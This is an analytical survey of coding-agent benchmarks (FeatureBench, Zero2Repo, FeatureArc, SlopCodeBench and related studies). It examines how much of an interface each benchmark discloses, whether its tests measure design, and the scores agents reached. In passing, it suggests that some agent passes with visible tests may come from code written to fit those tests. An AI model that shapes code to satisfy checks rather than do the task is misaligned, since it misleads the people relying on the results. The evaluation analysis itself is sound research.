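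## FeatureBench: features with given signatures, and what happens without them

In SWE-bench Pro, people have to write down the interface of every change. Zhou and colleagues avoid most of that work in FeatureBench by deleting a working feature from a Python project and asking the agent to write it again. The deleted code already has names and signatures, so a program can copy them into the prompt. The benchmark has 200 tasks from 24 projects, and the manual setup for all 24 took less than an hour.

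### How to delete a feature

The difficulty is working out which code belongs to the feature and which code the rest of the project still needs. Suppose the target is `export_csv` in the `reports` library. It calls two helpers: `quote_cell`, which nothing else uses, and `format_number`, which the library also uses to print summaries. The pipeline would handle this as follows:

1. A person specifies how to install the project, which takes about three minutes. The pipeline then runs the project's test files and keeps those that pass.
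2. It takes one test file, say `test_export.py`, as the source of the fail-to-pass tests. While these tests run, Python's tracing facility records which functions call which others. This produces a dependency graph, a map that links each function to the functions it calls.
3. A language model reads the test file and separates the objects it is meant to test from mere helpers. Here it picks `export_csv`.
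4. The pipeline samples up to five other test files that have different targets. They supply the pass-to-pass tests, and the pipeline marks every function they run.
5. Starting from `export_csv`, it follows the links in the graph. Any function that the pass-to-pass tests also use stays in the project, and the rest go. So `quote_cell` goes and `format_number` stays.
6. It deletes the code and checks the result. The pass-to-pass tests must still pass, the target tests must now mostly fail, and restoring the code must make everything pass again.
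7. It writes a prompt with a summary of the feature and, for each tested object, the import path, signature and a description. The description comes from the docstring, the explanatory text at the top of a Python function. If there is no docstring, a language model writes one from the deleted code.

This method can recover features that developers built up over many pull requests, which a benchmark based on single changes would miss. It also scales easily, and has produced 3,825 environments that could be used for training. But the boundary of a "feature" depends on which other tests the pipeline samples. If none of them printed a summary, the pipeline would remove `format_number` too, and the agent would start with a broken summary function without being told about it.

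The language model in step 3 is fairly reliable. Experts classified all 605 imports in the tests of a 30-task subset and identified 158 as real test targets. The model found 89% of these, and 81% of the imports it picked were correct.

The descriptions can reveal more than an interface. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* rates disclosure on a four-step scale: names and locations, observable behaviour, the method used, and text close enough to the code to transcribe. Zhou and colleagues publish a generated docstring for a method that computes gradients in a machine-learning library. According to the docstring, the method passes the calculation to its parent class, keeps the first four results "using [:4] slicing" and adds empty values to match the number of inputs. An agent could almost transcribe this description into code. A model that writes descriptions from the solution will sometimes reveal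 this much, though one example can't show how often.

### What the two levels leave behind

At Level 1, the agent works in the repository that remains after the deletion. At Level 2, it gets the same kind of interface but none of the original code, so it has to build the feature in an empty folder.

At Level 1, the agent can also get hints about the design from the remaining code. That code was developed with the feature in place, so parts of it may still depend on the feature, whereas in ordinary development nothing depends on a feature that nobody has written yet. For example, a command-line tool might still contain the call `export_csv(report, delimiter=";")`, and an intact `export_json` might show how the maintainers divided up the same job. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the surrounding code makes Level 1 "more guided", since the agent only has to complete the missing implementations.

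Level 2 removes these hints and lets the agent arrange its files however it likes, provided that the package's main file imports every object in the interface. The tests access everything through that file. The agent must still use the given names and signatures.

The automatic prompts don't always fit Level 2. One task is to write a function for layer normalization, a standard step in neural networks that rescales a layer's values. The code comes from Liger-Kernel, LinkedIn's library of fast routines for training language models. At Level 2, the agent is still told to integrate its function with the existing Liger framework, even though it can't see that framework and would score zero for using it.

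Zhou and colleagues conclude that Level 2 is substantially harder, but they have little evidence for this. The published percentages imply 166 tasks at Level 1 and 34 at Level 2. GPT-5.1-Codex solved 23 of the 166 (13.9%) and two of the 34 (5.9%). Gemini 3 Pro also solved two tasks at Level 2, and its success rate was slightly higher there than at Level 1.

### Thirty tasks without the interface

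To find out how much the interface matters, Zhou and colleagues removed the signatures and import paths from the prompts of the 30-task subset and reran two models. In another experiment, they let the models see the tests.

| What the agent gets | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the interface | 3 of 30 (10.0%) | 6 of 30 (20.0%) |
| Prompt without the interface | 1 of 30 (3.3%) | 5 of 30 (16.7%) |
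| Prompt and the tests | 18 of 30 (60.0%) | 19 of 30 (63.3%) |

FeatureBench calls the loss without the interface a "marked decline" and concludes that clear interfaces are critical. That may well be true, but one model solved only two fewer tasks and the other only one fewer, which is very weak evidence. If exactly two of Gemini's results changed, and each was equally likely to change in either direction, both would be losses one time in four.

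In another experiment on the same tasks, a senior engineer revised the 30 prompts by hand. GPT-5.1-Codex then solved six tasks instead of five, and Gemini still solved three. Zhou and colleagues call these results "highly consistent" with the originals. Without the interface, GPT-5.1-Codex solved five tasks, as many as it had solved with the interface before the revision. It is hard to treat a change of one task as noise when the prompts are revised and as a finding when the interface is removed.

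The agents may also have found the missing interface in the repository. The engineer's guide for Level 1 requires each tested object to keep its signature and docstring in the source file and lose only its body, so an agent could open that file and read what the prompt left out. It might also remember the function from training, since all the projects are public. The experiment therefore probably understates the effect of a name being truly unavailable, as `get_annotation` was in SWE-bench Verified's pylint task.

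Even a large drop would leave the cause unclear, as in SWE-bench Pro's similar experiment. Two agents given the layer normalization task without its interface could fail for different reasons. One might write a correct function that the test can't import only because it has a different name. The other might not realize that callers need to set a small constant that prevents division by zero, and leave out that parameter, which is a real mistake that the signature would have prevented. To tell such failures apart, someone would have to connect each failed solution to the names in the tests and run the tests again, which Zhou and colleagues didn't do.

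When the tests were visible, Gemini passed 15 more tasks and GPT-5.1-Codex passed 13 more, differences far too large to be noise. The agents already had the names that the tests provide, so the gain must come from something else, such as the exact expected results or the chance to run the tests and fix mistakes before submitting. Some of the extra passes may also come from code written to fit the tests.

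Zhou and colleagues write that stating the interface and expected behaviour "guarantees that a correct implementation will pass all associated tests". A signature prevents import errors, but a description can still omit a detail that the tests check, as 141 of SWE-bench Pro's descriptions did. The engineer who revised FeatureBench's prompts was supposed to make them complete, and the revision gained only one task, so obvious omissions are probably not the main cause of failure. Subtle omissions are harder to rule out because, under the guide, the engineer judges whether the prompt is sufficient but nobody has to pass the tests with it.

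### How large is the blank?

Zhou and colleagues criticize a rival benchmark, Commit0, in which agents rebuild whole Python libraries, as "fill-in-the-blank". Commit0 removes the bodies of functions and classes but leaves their definitions, so the library's architecture remains visible. FeatureBench, they write, removes definitions, imports and associated logic, which leaves the feature "fully absent". This only partly matches the engineer's guide, in which the tested objects keep their definitions, as they would in Commit0. The two benchmarks differ in how they treat helpers such as `quote_cell`, which Commit0 would leave empty for the agent to complete and FeatureBench deletes entirely.

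That difference matters because most of the code is in the helpers. At Level 1, the average reference solution has 790 lines in 29 functions, spread over about 16 files. The tests for the 30-task subset import 158 tested objects, or about five per task. An object can be a class with several methods, so it can only be compared roughly with the 29 functions, but the prompt clearly leaves much of the internal structure unstated. The agent has to decide which helpers to write, how they pass data to each other and where to put them, just as it would in the CSV example if the prompt specified only `export_csv`.

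The 790 lines probably overstate the work somewhat. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6's patches with the reference solutions on tasks the model solved, and on FeatureBench the model's patches were smaller. The reference consists of whatever code the tracing marked for deletion, and an agent can apparently pass the tests with less. The smaller patches are also evidence that the agent has some freedom in how it builds the feature.

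Task sizes also vary widely. The average deletion is 110 lines for the web framework FastAPI and 3,283 lines for the packaging tool setuptools. "Fill in the blank" describes a 110-line gap with a stated signature better than it describes 3,283 missing lines in 50 files.

These tasks were hard for models at release. GPT-5.1-Codex solved 12.5% of the full set, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 11.0% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 74.4% of SWE-bench Verified. Part of the gap comes from all-or-nothing grading, since a task has about 63 fail-to-pass tests on average. With OpenHands, an open-source agent framework, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 45.5% of these tests on average but solved only 10.5% of the tasks. For the machine-learning library TRL, it passed 97.9% of the tests but got no credit.

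Scores have risen since then. In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues posted new results for the 30-task subset, in which Claude Opus 4.7 solved 14 tasks (46.7%) and GPT-5.5 solved eight (26.7%). The best models at release had solved six. The subset seems easier than the full benchmark, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored about twice as high on it, so 46.7% isn't comparable with the 12.5% above. Models released after May would probably do better.

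Most of the failures that Zhou and colleagues examined look like programming mistakes. When Claude Opus 4.5 failed, the most common error was a `NameError`, which Python raises when code uses an undefined name. They attribute this to changes that span several files, where the model edits one file and loses track of dependencies in the others. They also found that the model often guessed how a component in another file worked instead of opening the file to check. Stating the target's signature doesn't prevent either kind of mistake.

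So the low scores show that a given interface doesn't make the work trivial, but they don't show that the benchmark tests design. Suppose two agents rebuild a feature behind the same five signatures. One divides it into small functions that other developers could reuse, and the other writes a single 800-line function with the same code copied into several places. If both pass, they get the same score. Poor structure lowers an agent's score only if it leads to a wrong result or breaks another feature. Neither agent had to choose the five signatures, which are the part of the design that other developers would have to work with.

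### What other feature benchmarks disclose

Two earlier benchmarks, FEA-Bench and NoCode-bench, differ from FeatureBench in how much of the interface they reveal. For the CSV feature, FeatureBench would state only `export_csv`, and FEA-Bench would state both `export_csv` and `quote_cell`. NoCode-bench would show the agent the new page of the user manual and might add a missing name.

*FEA-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,401 pull requests that add functions or classes to Python projects. A program compares the code before and after each change and extracts the signature and docstring of every new component, whether or not a test calls it. The agent gets these along with the text of the pull request, and must use the original names. The paper calls the tasks "semi-guided". On average, about 87 of the 128 changed lines belong to the new components. The other 41 are elsewhere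 in the project, and the agent has to work out where to make those changes.

Their experiments provide part of what FeatureBench's lack, because they keep the names fixed and vary the amount of explanation. When DeepSeek-R1 saw the files that needed changing, it solved 8.35% of the tasks (about 117) with signatures alone and 9.92% (about 139) with docstrings and related changes to non-code files added. The extra guidance therefore helped somewhat even though the model didn't have to guess names. On a 200-task subset, however, several models did as well or better with signatures alone. The models wrote each answer in one attempt and couldn't run code, so the size of the effect may be different for current agents.

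In *Doc2Feat-Bench* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), formerly NoCode-bench, the agent receives the changes that developers made to a project's documentation and must make the software match. Good documentation names the functions that users call, so it naturally discloses much of the public interface. But tests often call things that users never see. In 276 of the 634 tasks, the tests produced import or attribute errors before the change, which typically mean that a name doesn't exist yet.

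Jiang and colleagues deal with such names by computing "identifier hints", which list the names that are new in both the code and the tests and that the documentation doesn't already mention. This is the smallest set of names that the agent could not otherwise know. A hint contains no parameters or return type, so the agent may still have to guess those. The benchmark comes in versions with and without hints, so users can choose how much disclosure to accept. None of the paper's three research questions compares the two versions, although its 634 tasks would measure the effect of names far better than FeatureBench's 30.

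Jiang and colleagues also had human reviewers check 238 of the tasks. The reviewers kept 114 and rejected 73 for poor tests. In about 16 of those 73, the tests mainly updated names or imports without checking any new behaviour. A hint could supply nearly everything the tests check in these tasks, much as a disclosed signature could in SWE-bench Pro's NodeBB task.

*Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* also covers FeatBench, another set of feature tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote patches that were larger than the reference solutions on FeatBench but smaller on FeatureBench. The paper concludes that users should check the hints in each benchmark before interpreting its scores. The difference in size can't by itself show that hints are responsible, because the two benchmarks also take their reference solutions from different projects.

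One of Jiang and colleagues' tasks shows how tests can catch a bad design without requiring a particular solution. The task asks for a pylint option that hides the header above each module's results. The maintainers wrote a new class, `NoHeaderReporter`, for this. DeepSeek-V3 instead changed an existing class that prints coloured output. Its version passed every fail-to-pass test, so those tests didn't depend on the maintainers' class, but it failed many pass-to-pass tests because it broke the existing output. In 39% of the 160 failures that Jiang and colleagues examined, the agent had likewise tried to add a feature by directly changing the code of an existing feature.

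## Zero2Repo: whole repositories built to an interface contract

Unlike a feature task, which starts from code that other developers have organized, a greenfield task starts from an empty or nearly empty workspace, so the agent should do most of the design. But the tests for a whole library can call hundreds of functions, and a benchmark that discloses all of them may leave the agent very little to design.

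### Commit0: a library of empty functions

*COMMIT0* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark of this kind, built from 54 Python libraries. It replaces the body of every public function with `pass`, a statement that does nothing, and deletes the private functions. It counts a function as public if it has a docstring, so documented helpers keep their names and signatures. The agent gets the emptied files, the library's documentation and the unit tests, which it can run without limit.

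The repository's structure is decided before the agent starts, although the paper's subtitle is "Library Generation from Scratch". In the `reports` example, the repository would already contain `reports/export.py` with an empty `export_csv`. The agent writes the algorithms and any missing helpers.

That was still hard for models in 2024. On 16 of the smaller libraries, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first drafts passed 17.8% of the tests, and the drafts it revised using test results passed 29.3%.

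### NL2Repo-Bench: an empty folder and a complete plan

*NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long and colleagues, 2025) removes the files as well. The agent gets an empty workspace and a long document that describes one of 104 Python libraries. Under the instructions in the appendix, the people who write these documents must include the library's complete directory layout and the name, signature and file location of every function and class, so the agent has to create a structure that it didn't choose. The paper describes this setting as having "no scaffolding or signatures", which is true only of the workspace.

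The benchmark discloses this much because it grades with the project's original tests. Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out in *E2E-SWE* that such tests may depend on private helpers that a correct rewrite need not copy.

The best agent in the 2025 paper passed 40.2% of the tests on average, and no model passed every test for more than five libraries. Many failures were import errors, and others came from signatures that didn't match the tests, although the documents are supposed to specify both import paths and signatures. When the best agent could see the tests, its average rose to 59.4% and the number of libraries it completed rose from three to 18. Newer models do better. NVIDIA's page for DeepSeek-V4-Flash lists an average of 69.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

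### What a Zero2Repo agent receives

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Repo*, rewrote the tests so that the agent needs to know only how users call the finished software. The benchmark came out in October 2026 with 17 tasks based on open-source projects. Nine are in Python, and the rest are in TypeScript, Go, C, C++ and Zig. FeatureBench's Level 2 also starts in an empty folder, but there the agent rebuilds one feature, and here it builds the whole project from two documents:

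- The product requirements document describes each feature, including boundary cases and failures.
- The interface contract covers the package and the functions and commands that users call.

The agent has two hours. It can't reach GitHub or install the original project, and it submits its work by writing a one-line marker file. The grader then copies the workspace into a fresh environment without network access, adds the hidden tests and runs them. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

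NL2Repo-Bench restores the original project's packaging files and tests before grading, so mistakes in the agent's own packaging may go unnoticed. Zero2Repo's grader adds only the tests. It doesn't install or build anything, so if the project needs a compiled program, the agent must leave one in the workspace.

### A TOML parser and its `parse_float` argument

The first task, Tomlparse, comes from tomli, a Python library that reads configuration files in the TOML format. One of its features lets the parser return decimal numbers as `Decimal` values, which can be useful in programs that handle prices. Python normally stores 0.1 as a binary fraction that is slightly too large, whereas `Decimal` stores it exactly.

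A library designer could offer this through a `use_decimal=True` switch or a parser object with settings. The contract instead specifies `tomlparse.loads(s, *, parse_float=float)`. The caller supplies a function, and the parser passes it the text of each decimal number:

```python
tomlparse.loads("a = 1\nb = 0.1", parse_float=Decimal)
# {"a": 1, "b": Decimal("0.1")}
```

The hidden tests pass `Decimal` as the converter and check that `0.1` becomes exactly `Decimal("0.1")`. A parser that reads the number as an ordinary float before converting it fails, because it returns a value beginning 0.1000000000000000055. Integers must bypass the converter.

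The contract also covers misuse. If the supplied function returns a dictionary or a list, the parser must raise `ValueError` but not its subclass `TOMLDecodeError`, which the requirements reserve for invalid TOML. Few developers would come up with this rule on their own.

Withholding the contract would not return the main decision to the agent, because the requirements document already describes an optional converter that the caller supplies. It is also a familiar design, since Python's built-in TOML module has the same argument. For this task, the documents divide the design as follows:

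| Part of the design | What the task fixes | What the agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Package name, functions, parameters, defaults and return types | Nothing that the tests call |
| Errors | The type of error for each kind of failure | How the parser detects the problem |
| Code structure | Only the public entry points | Files, internal classes and private functions |
| Algorithm | Nothing | How to scan the text and store nested tables |
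| Project setup | Language and installed tools | Configuration files and the agent's own tests |

### How the hidden tests avoid the original design

Yang and colleagues had language models rewrite each project's tests to use only the interfaces in the contract. The new tests don't call private helpers or assume a particular file layout. For the pylint task in SWE-bench Verified, this approach would have meant checking the finished diagrams instead of importing `get_annotation`. The expected results also come from outside the agent's code. For example, one test of a signing library calculates the correct signature independently and compares it with the library's output.

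A reference implementation, adapted from the original project, must then pass every test, and deliberately broken implementations must fail. The pipeline makes the broken versions by changing a working solution so that it violates a stated rule, replacing it with an empty shell, or adding a forbidden shortcut. Reviews of this kind exposed a set of tests that accepted a program that violated a ban on reading or writing files.

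The broken versions are a good check for false positives. The reference implementation is a weaker check for false negatives, because it comes from the original project and may share unstated choices with the tests. Solutions that agents write independently are better evidence. For 16 of the 17 tasks, at least one agent in the published results passed all the tests. No agent did so for the remaining task, a navigation filter written in C, so the published runs don't show that an independent design can pass its tests.

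### Results for 18 configurations

Yang and colleagues tested 18 configurations, each pairing a model with an agent framework, the software that lets it edit files and run commands. GPT-6 Astra solved 15 of the 17 tasks in Codex but 12 in OpenCode. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 14 in OpenCode and 11 in Claude Code. The two weakest configurations solved one task each. Only one run per task counted for each configuration, so some of these differences may be due to luck.

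Memory may have helped the agents, because the first 11 tasks come from well-known projects that the models have probably seen in training. The benchmark changes the projects' names, but a model can still recognize what it is building. Across all configurations, agents succeeded in 51% of attempts at these 11 tasks and 31% of attempts at the six later ones. The later tasks may be harder, and they use different languages, so the gap can't be attributed to memory alone. Still, an agent that remembers tomli's code can also copy its internal structure, which the contract doesn't specify.

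### Missing behaviour or mismatched details?

Of the 306 runs, 172 failed. In 51 of these, the grader never produced a complete result, mostly because the agent ran out of time or stopped without submitting. Of the other 121 failed runs, 95 passed at least 90% of the hidden tests, including 23 that passed at least 99%. GPT-6 Astra failed twice in Codex, passing 505 of 507 tests in one run and 308 of 320 in the other.

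Such near misses could mean that the agent left out a required behaviour, or that its working code differed from the tests in some detail. Yang and colleagues don't trace individual failures to causes, so their results can't show which. The percentages also measure failed tests rather than mistakes. One misunderstanding can cause 30 tests to fail, and passing 90% of a 500-test suite still leaves 50 failures.

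On a task to write a YAML parser, three runs passed all 507 tests, so agents can satisfy these tests from the public documents, although they may have guessed a detail or remembered it. Three other runs each failed two tests, which could point to an unclear rule, but the paper doesn't report whether they failed the same two.

The E2E-SWE benchmark has a similar design and offers better evidence. Its 186 greenfield tasks have newly written tests that use public interfaces, and the best model solved 67.7% of the tasks. Ding, Bi and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 examine the failures in 744 attempts by four models. In 29 attempts, it attributed at least one failed test to a fault in the task. Judging by the models' average scores, about 380 attempts failed, so Opus found the task at least partly at fault in roughly one failed attempt in 13. Opus was also one of the four models tested, and its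 verdicts may be wrong. If Zero2Repo's tests are about as fair, most of its near misses are the agents' own errors.

### Does a public contract leave the real design work?

The case for contracts is that developers often work to them. A team that replaces an existing library has to keep the library's interface, or programs that use it will break. Teams also agree on interfaces in advance so that different people can build the parts. Ding, Bi and colleagues describe a workflow in which a person writes a specification with a language model's help and an agent then implements it. Their benchmark tests only the implementation. *RealBench* (2026) gives the agent even more, including package and class diagrams with a signature for every method, whereas a Zero2Repo contract reveals little about the program's internals.

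The objection is that the public interface is much of what a designer contributes to a new library. Zero2Repo's Optlyn task is based on Click, a Python framework for writing command-line programs. Click's central idea is that a programmer turns an ordinary function into a command by adding a short marker, called a decorator, above it. Tests of such a framework have to define commands, so the contract has to disclose how to define them. Grading only through the command line would not avoid this, because a framework's users are programmers who call it from their own code.

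For a TOML parser, by contrast, the public interface is a couple of functions, and most of the work is in implementing them. Still, disclosing Click's main invention doesn't make the remaining work easy. Only two of the 18 configurations solved Optlyn, compared with 14 for Tomlparse.

In *Repo0*, Chen, Teng and colleagues (2026) regard the internal architecture as the main difficulty in building software from scratch, and criticize NL2Repo-Bench for supplying a "golden repository architecture". The criticism is fair for NL2Repo-Bench and Commit0, but not for Zero2Repo, which leaves the architecture to the agent.

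A contract can still reveal much of a repository's architecture if the tests import from many files. Sas, Mitrović and colleagues (2026), in *The Code of Theseus*, had an agent rebuild 29 Commit0 libraries from contracts that listed everything the tests import. These contracts named between 7% and 100% of a library's modules (its Python files), with a median of 67%. Zero2Repo's rewritten tests use only public entry points, so its contracts probably reveal less, but nobody has measured this.

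The same experiment also tested whether hidden tests can detect differences in the architecture that the contract leaves open. In one condition, the agent got a short description of the library's purpose, the contract and some of the tests. In the other, it also got requirements and an architecture document that a language model had reconstructed from the original code. The extra documents made the agent's choice of modules outside the contract more like the original, raising the match from 0.54 to 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of hidden tests passed hardly changed, rising from 33.7% to 35.8%, but most runs used up their step limit, which may have masked a benefit.

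A repository can resemble the original without being well designed. In *ICAE-Bench*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to judge quality directly by having a language model review the structure of each finished project. GPT-5.5 passed 37.2% of the functional tests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 21.8%, but their design ratings were almost the same, at 36.5 and 37.5 out of 100. A language model's opinion is a rough measure of design, but if the ratings are even roughly right, passing more tests doesn't mean that an agent has organized its code better. Neither Zero2Repo nor FeatureBench grades how the code is organized.

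## FeatureArc and SlopCodeBench: making agents extend their own code

Tests can indirectly reveal something about a program's structure if the agent has to keep extending the program. Suppose an agent builds CSV export for the `reports` library as one long function that selects the columns, formats the numbers and joins the cells, and the code passes its tests. When users later ask for JSON and Excel export, the agent has to split up that function or copy it twice, and either can introduce mistakes. If it had kept the formatting separate, it would only need to add two short functions. Poor structure should eventually lead to failed tests or extra work.

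FeatureArc and SlopCodeBench both make agents extend their own code. FeatureArc gives the agent a new interface contract at every stage, while SlopCodeBench specifies only the finished program's external behavior.

### FeatureArc: a contract at every stage

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs how developers extended real features over time. Its pipeline finds a series of related changes in a project's history, removes them from the final version of the code and turns each one into a stage of a task. The 73 tasks have 2 to 10 stages each (3.6 on average) and come from 53 repositories in Python, Go, TypeScript and Rust. In one task, the first stage adds `app.run()`, which starts a run and returns its identifier. The second adds `app.runAndWait()`, which also waits for the run to finish, and the third adds file uploads.

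The agent works in one continuous session. At each stage, it receives a requirements document and a contract with the names, signatures, constants and error messages that the new behaviour needs. A language model writes both documents, using the developers' change and the hidden tests. Hidden tests run after every stage, but the agent never learns the results, and the next stage starts from whatever code it has written. A final set of tests checks the whole feature.

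An omitted name does more damage here than in a single-stage task because later stages may also depend on it. Wang and colleagues therefore scanned 100 candidate tasks for identifiers that the tests use but the specifications omit, and used the results to find contracts that needed revision. For the CSV test, this scan would flag `export_csv` if the specification didn't mention it. Doc2Feat-Bench's identifier hints come from a similar comparison. The check takes little effort and would have flagged `get_annotation` in SWE-bench Verified's pylint task.

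A scan for names can't detect a wrong parameter type or an unstated output format. To find such faults, Wang and colleagues ran several models on the candidates and inspected the results. They removed seven tasks this way before the manual checks, five of them because the whole-feature tests required behaviour missing from the specifications.

The remaining tests seem fairly well matched to the specifications. One author examined 60 stages in which the agent's own tests covered every requirement and passed, but the hidden tests failed. In 46 of them, the first failed expectation was stated in the specifications or followed from them. In the other 14, it followed from the existing code.

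Interface mismatches still stopped the tests from compiling in about 140 of the 1,304 stages that failed their new tests. About three quarters of the missing names were in the current specification or an earlier one, so the agents had received them. Wang and colleagues don't explain the other quarter, which could be names from the existing code or names that the scan missed.

### Why success falls from 62.7% to 28.5%

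Across ten agents, 62.7% of first stages passed, but only 28.5% of runs ended with a working feature. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 83.6% of first stages and completed 49.3% of the features.

Some of this drop is unavoidable, because a complete feature requires several successes in a row. Agents passed the first stage 62.7% of the time and, when all earlier stages had passed, the next one 70.1% of the time. Multiplying these rates predicts 44% success on two-stage tasks, and the actual rate was 44.4%. The pass rate was slightly higher after the first stage and didn't decline at later stages, so there is no sign here that working code became harder to extend. However, strong agents on easy tasks are more likely to reach later stages, which could hide such an effect. Agents completed only 1.5% of tasks with five or more stages, although the same arithmetic predicts 15% for five stages.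 Poor code structure might contribute to that gap, as might harder requirements.

Wang and colleagues trace most later failures to inherited defects, errors left over from an earlier stage. After a failed stage, agents passed the next stage's new tests 22.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% after a passed one. In 72.9% of failed later stages, a majority of the three language models used to review the run records attributed the failure at least partly to an earlier error. Agents failed to notice the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure.

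FeatureArc is good evidence that agents overlook their own bugs, but weak evidence about how well they design code, because inherited bugs can make later tests fail whether or not the design is good. Suppose `export_csv` fails to put quotation marks around "Oslo, Norway", and the next stage adds a function that emails the CSV file. The email tests can fail because of the missing quotation marks, even if the agent divided its code sensibly. A correct but badly organized 800-line function would not cause such a failure.

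### SlopCodeBench: only outward behaviour

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) starts the agent in an empty folder and has it build a program over three to eight stages. Its 36 handwritten problems have 196 stages in total. One of its rules is "No prescribed internal interfaces". The tests run the finished program from the command line or through a web interface, so they don't depend on the names of functions inside it.

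In the problem `code_search`, the agent builds a tool that searches source code:

1. Search Python files for exact text or regular expressions.
2. Add JavaScript and C++.
3. Find patterns in the structure of the code, with placeholders such as `$X`.
4. Add selector rules and automatic fixes.
5. Add Go, Rust and Java.

The first specification gives the command, its options, and the formats of the search rules and results. It doesn't mention any files, classes or functions. An agent that scatters Python-specific code through its program will have to rewrite much of it at stages 2 and 5. But the rule format already includes a `languages` field at stage 1, when the only permitted value is `python`, so a careful agent could guess that other languages will follow.

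Each stage of SlopCodeBench begins in a fresh session, and only the agent's files carry over. The agent has to read its old program to understand it, so good structure should help more than in FeatureArc, where the agent can still refer to the earlier conversation.

No agent in the paper solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test, including those from earlier stages, at 14.8% of stages. In November 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* on this measure with 16.3%. GPT-5.5 passed 66.8% of stages when only the tests for explicitly described functions counted. Much of the difference comes from edge cases that the agent must infer and from earlier mistakes that still count against it. Orlanski and colleagues also discarded problems that leading agents could solve in one attempt. They confirmed that every problem was solvable in principle, but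 because no agent solved one completely, it is hard to tell how many failures are due to overly strict tests.

### Measuring the decline in structure

SlopCodeBench also measures the code directly, without counting the result towards the pass rate. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. *Structural erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and so grows with every branch. Each function gets a weight:

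weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of all functions' combined weight that comes from functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one 100-line function of complexity 16 and four 25-line functions of complexity 4. The large function weighs 16 × √100 = 160 and the small ones weigh 4 × √25 = 20 each, so erosion is 160/240, or 0.67.

That is close to the agents' average of 0.68, while 473 open-source Python repositories averaged 0.34. Erosion rose during 77% of agent runs and verbosity during 75.5%. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's `main()` function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The agent had replaced Python's standard tool for reading command-line options with a loop that repeated nearly the same two branches for each of seven options.

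Erosion also rose about five times faster per step for agents than for the human repositories. This comparison is rough because an agent's step adds a substantial feature to a small program, while a human step is a sampled commit from a project of any size. It is still fairly clear that agents tend to add new logic to functions that are already large.

It is much less clear whether this harms the agent's later work. A program's erosion had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next stage (−0.018), and it correlated much more weakly with the next stage's cost (0.167) than program length did (0.502). A prompt that told agents to avoid sloppy code reduced GPT-5.5's erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages it fully passed fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, a GPT-6 Sol run had the most eroded code and the second-highest pass rate.

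These results weaken the argument for using later stages to test design. Perhaps erosion is a poor measure of design, or agents can work with code that people would find hard to work with. The programs may also be too small for structure to matter much.

### What a new contract gives away

| | FeatureArc | SlopCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An existing project | An empty folder |
| What each stage specifies | Behaviour, names, signatures and errors | Behaviour, commands and data formats |
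| What the agent keeps | Its code and the conversation | Its code |
| What it designs | The code behind the stated interface | The whole internal structure |
| Direct measures of structure | None | Erosion and verbosity |

In FeatureArc, each new contract includes the next step of the developers' design. If the maintainers of `reports` had introduced a shared `Exporter` class when they added JSON, and the tests used it, the second contract would include that class. An agent that had written one long CSV function would then learn from the contract how to reorganize that function. The first contract also helps the agent avoid mistakes from the start, because it comes from an interface that the developers successfully extended.

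In SlopCodeBench, the second specification would require only that `--format json` produce JSON. The agent would have to decide whether to reorganize the old code or copy it. A failure at the second stage could still be due to a bug, a harder requirement or an overly strict test rather than that design choice.

### Separating design from plain bugs

To isolate the effect of design, researchers need to give the same agent the same next task on starting programs that work equally well but are designed differently. Several studies do part of this.

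*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that continued their own code with agents that started each round from a reference solution. Most agents scored 22 to 40 points higher when they started from the reference. But an agent working on its own code had to stop at its first failure and scored zero for every remaining round, so the gap doesn't measure how hard its code was to extend.

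Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, running each later task once from the developers' code and once from the agent's own, for 1,996 pairs of runs. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the new tasks when they started from their own code. In two thirds of the pairs, however, the agent's code already failed earlier tests. In the 647 pairs where it passed them, agents completed 56.6% of the tasks from their own code without breaking earlier behaviour, and 54.3% from the developers' code. This is good evidence that bugs rather than poor structure cause most of the drop in performance in short sequences of small changes. The typical developer change was only 17 lines in one file, so agents had little opportunity to introduce bad architecture.

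Hidden interfaces complicate even this result, because most of the tests came from the developers and 26% of the inherited failures involved missing names, missing attributes or mismatched signatures. Some of that code may have worked under a different name. When Pan and colleagues looked only at cases where the inherited code ran but gave wrong results, agents still solved 4.4 points fewer new tasks.

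Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found that agent code was usually harder to build on than human code, even when it passed the existing tests. They removed the bodies of selected functions, had agents rewrite them, and then set the original benchmark task on both the agents' version and the human one. Success was lower on agent code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 points. Standard complexity measures mostly didn't explain the difference. The clearest predictors were changes in input validation and error handling, so the two versions probably behaved differently in ways the tests missed. Because the agents had to keep the original function signatures, the experiment didn't test how they would have divided the code.

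*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) compared cleaner and messier versions of repositories with the same outward behaviour. Over 660 trials, Claude Code passed equally often on both, but it used 7–8% fewer tokens on the cleaner code. The paired versions shared the same architecture, so the study did not test how the choice of design affects agents.

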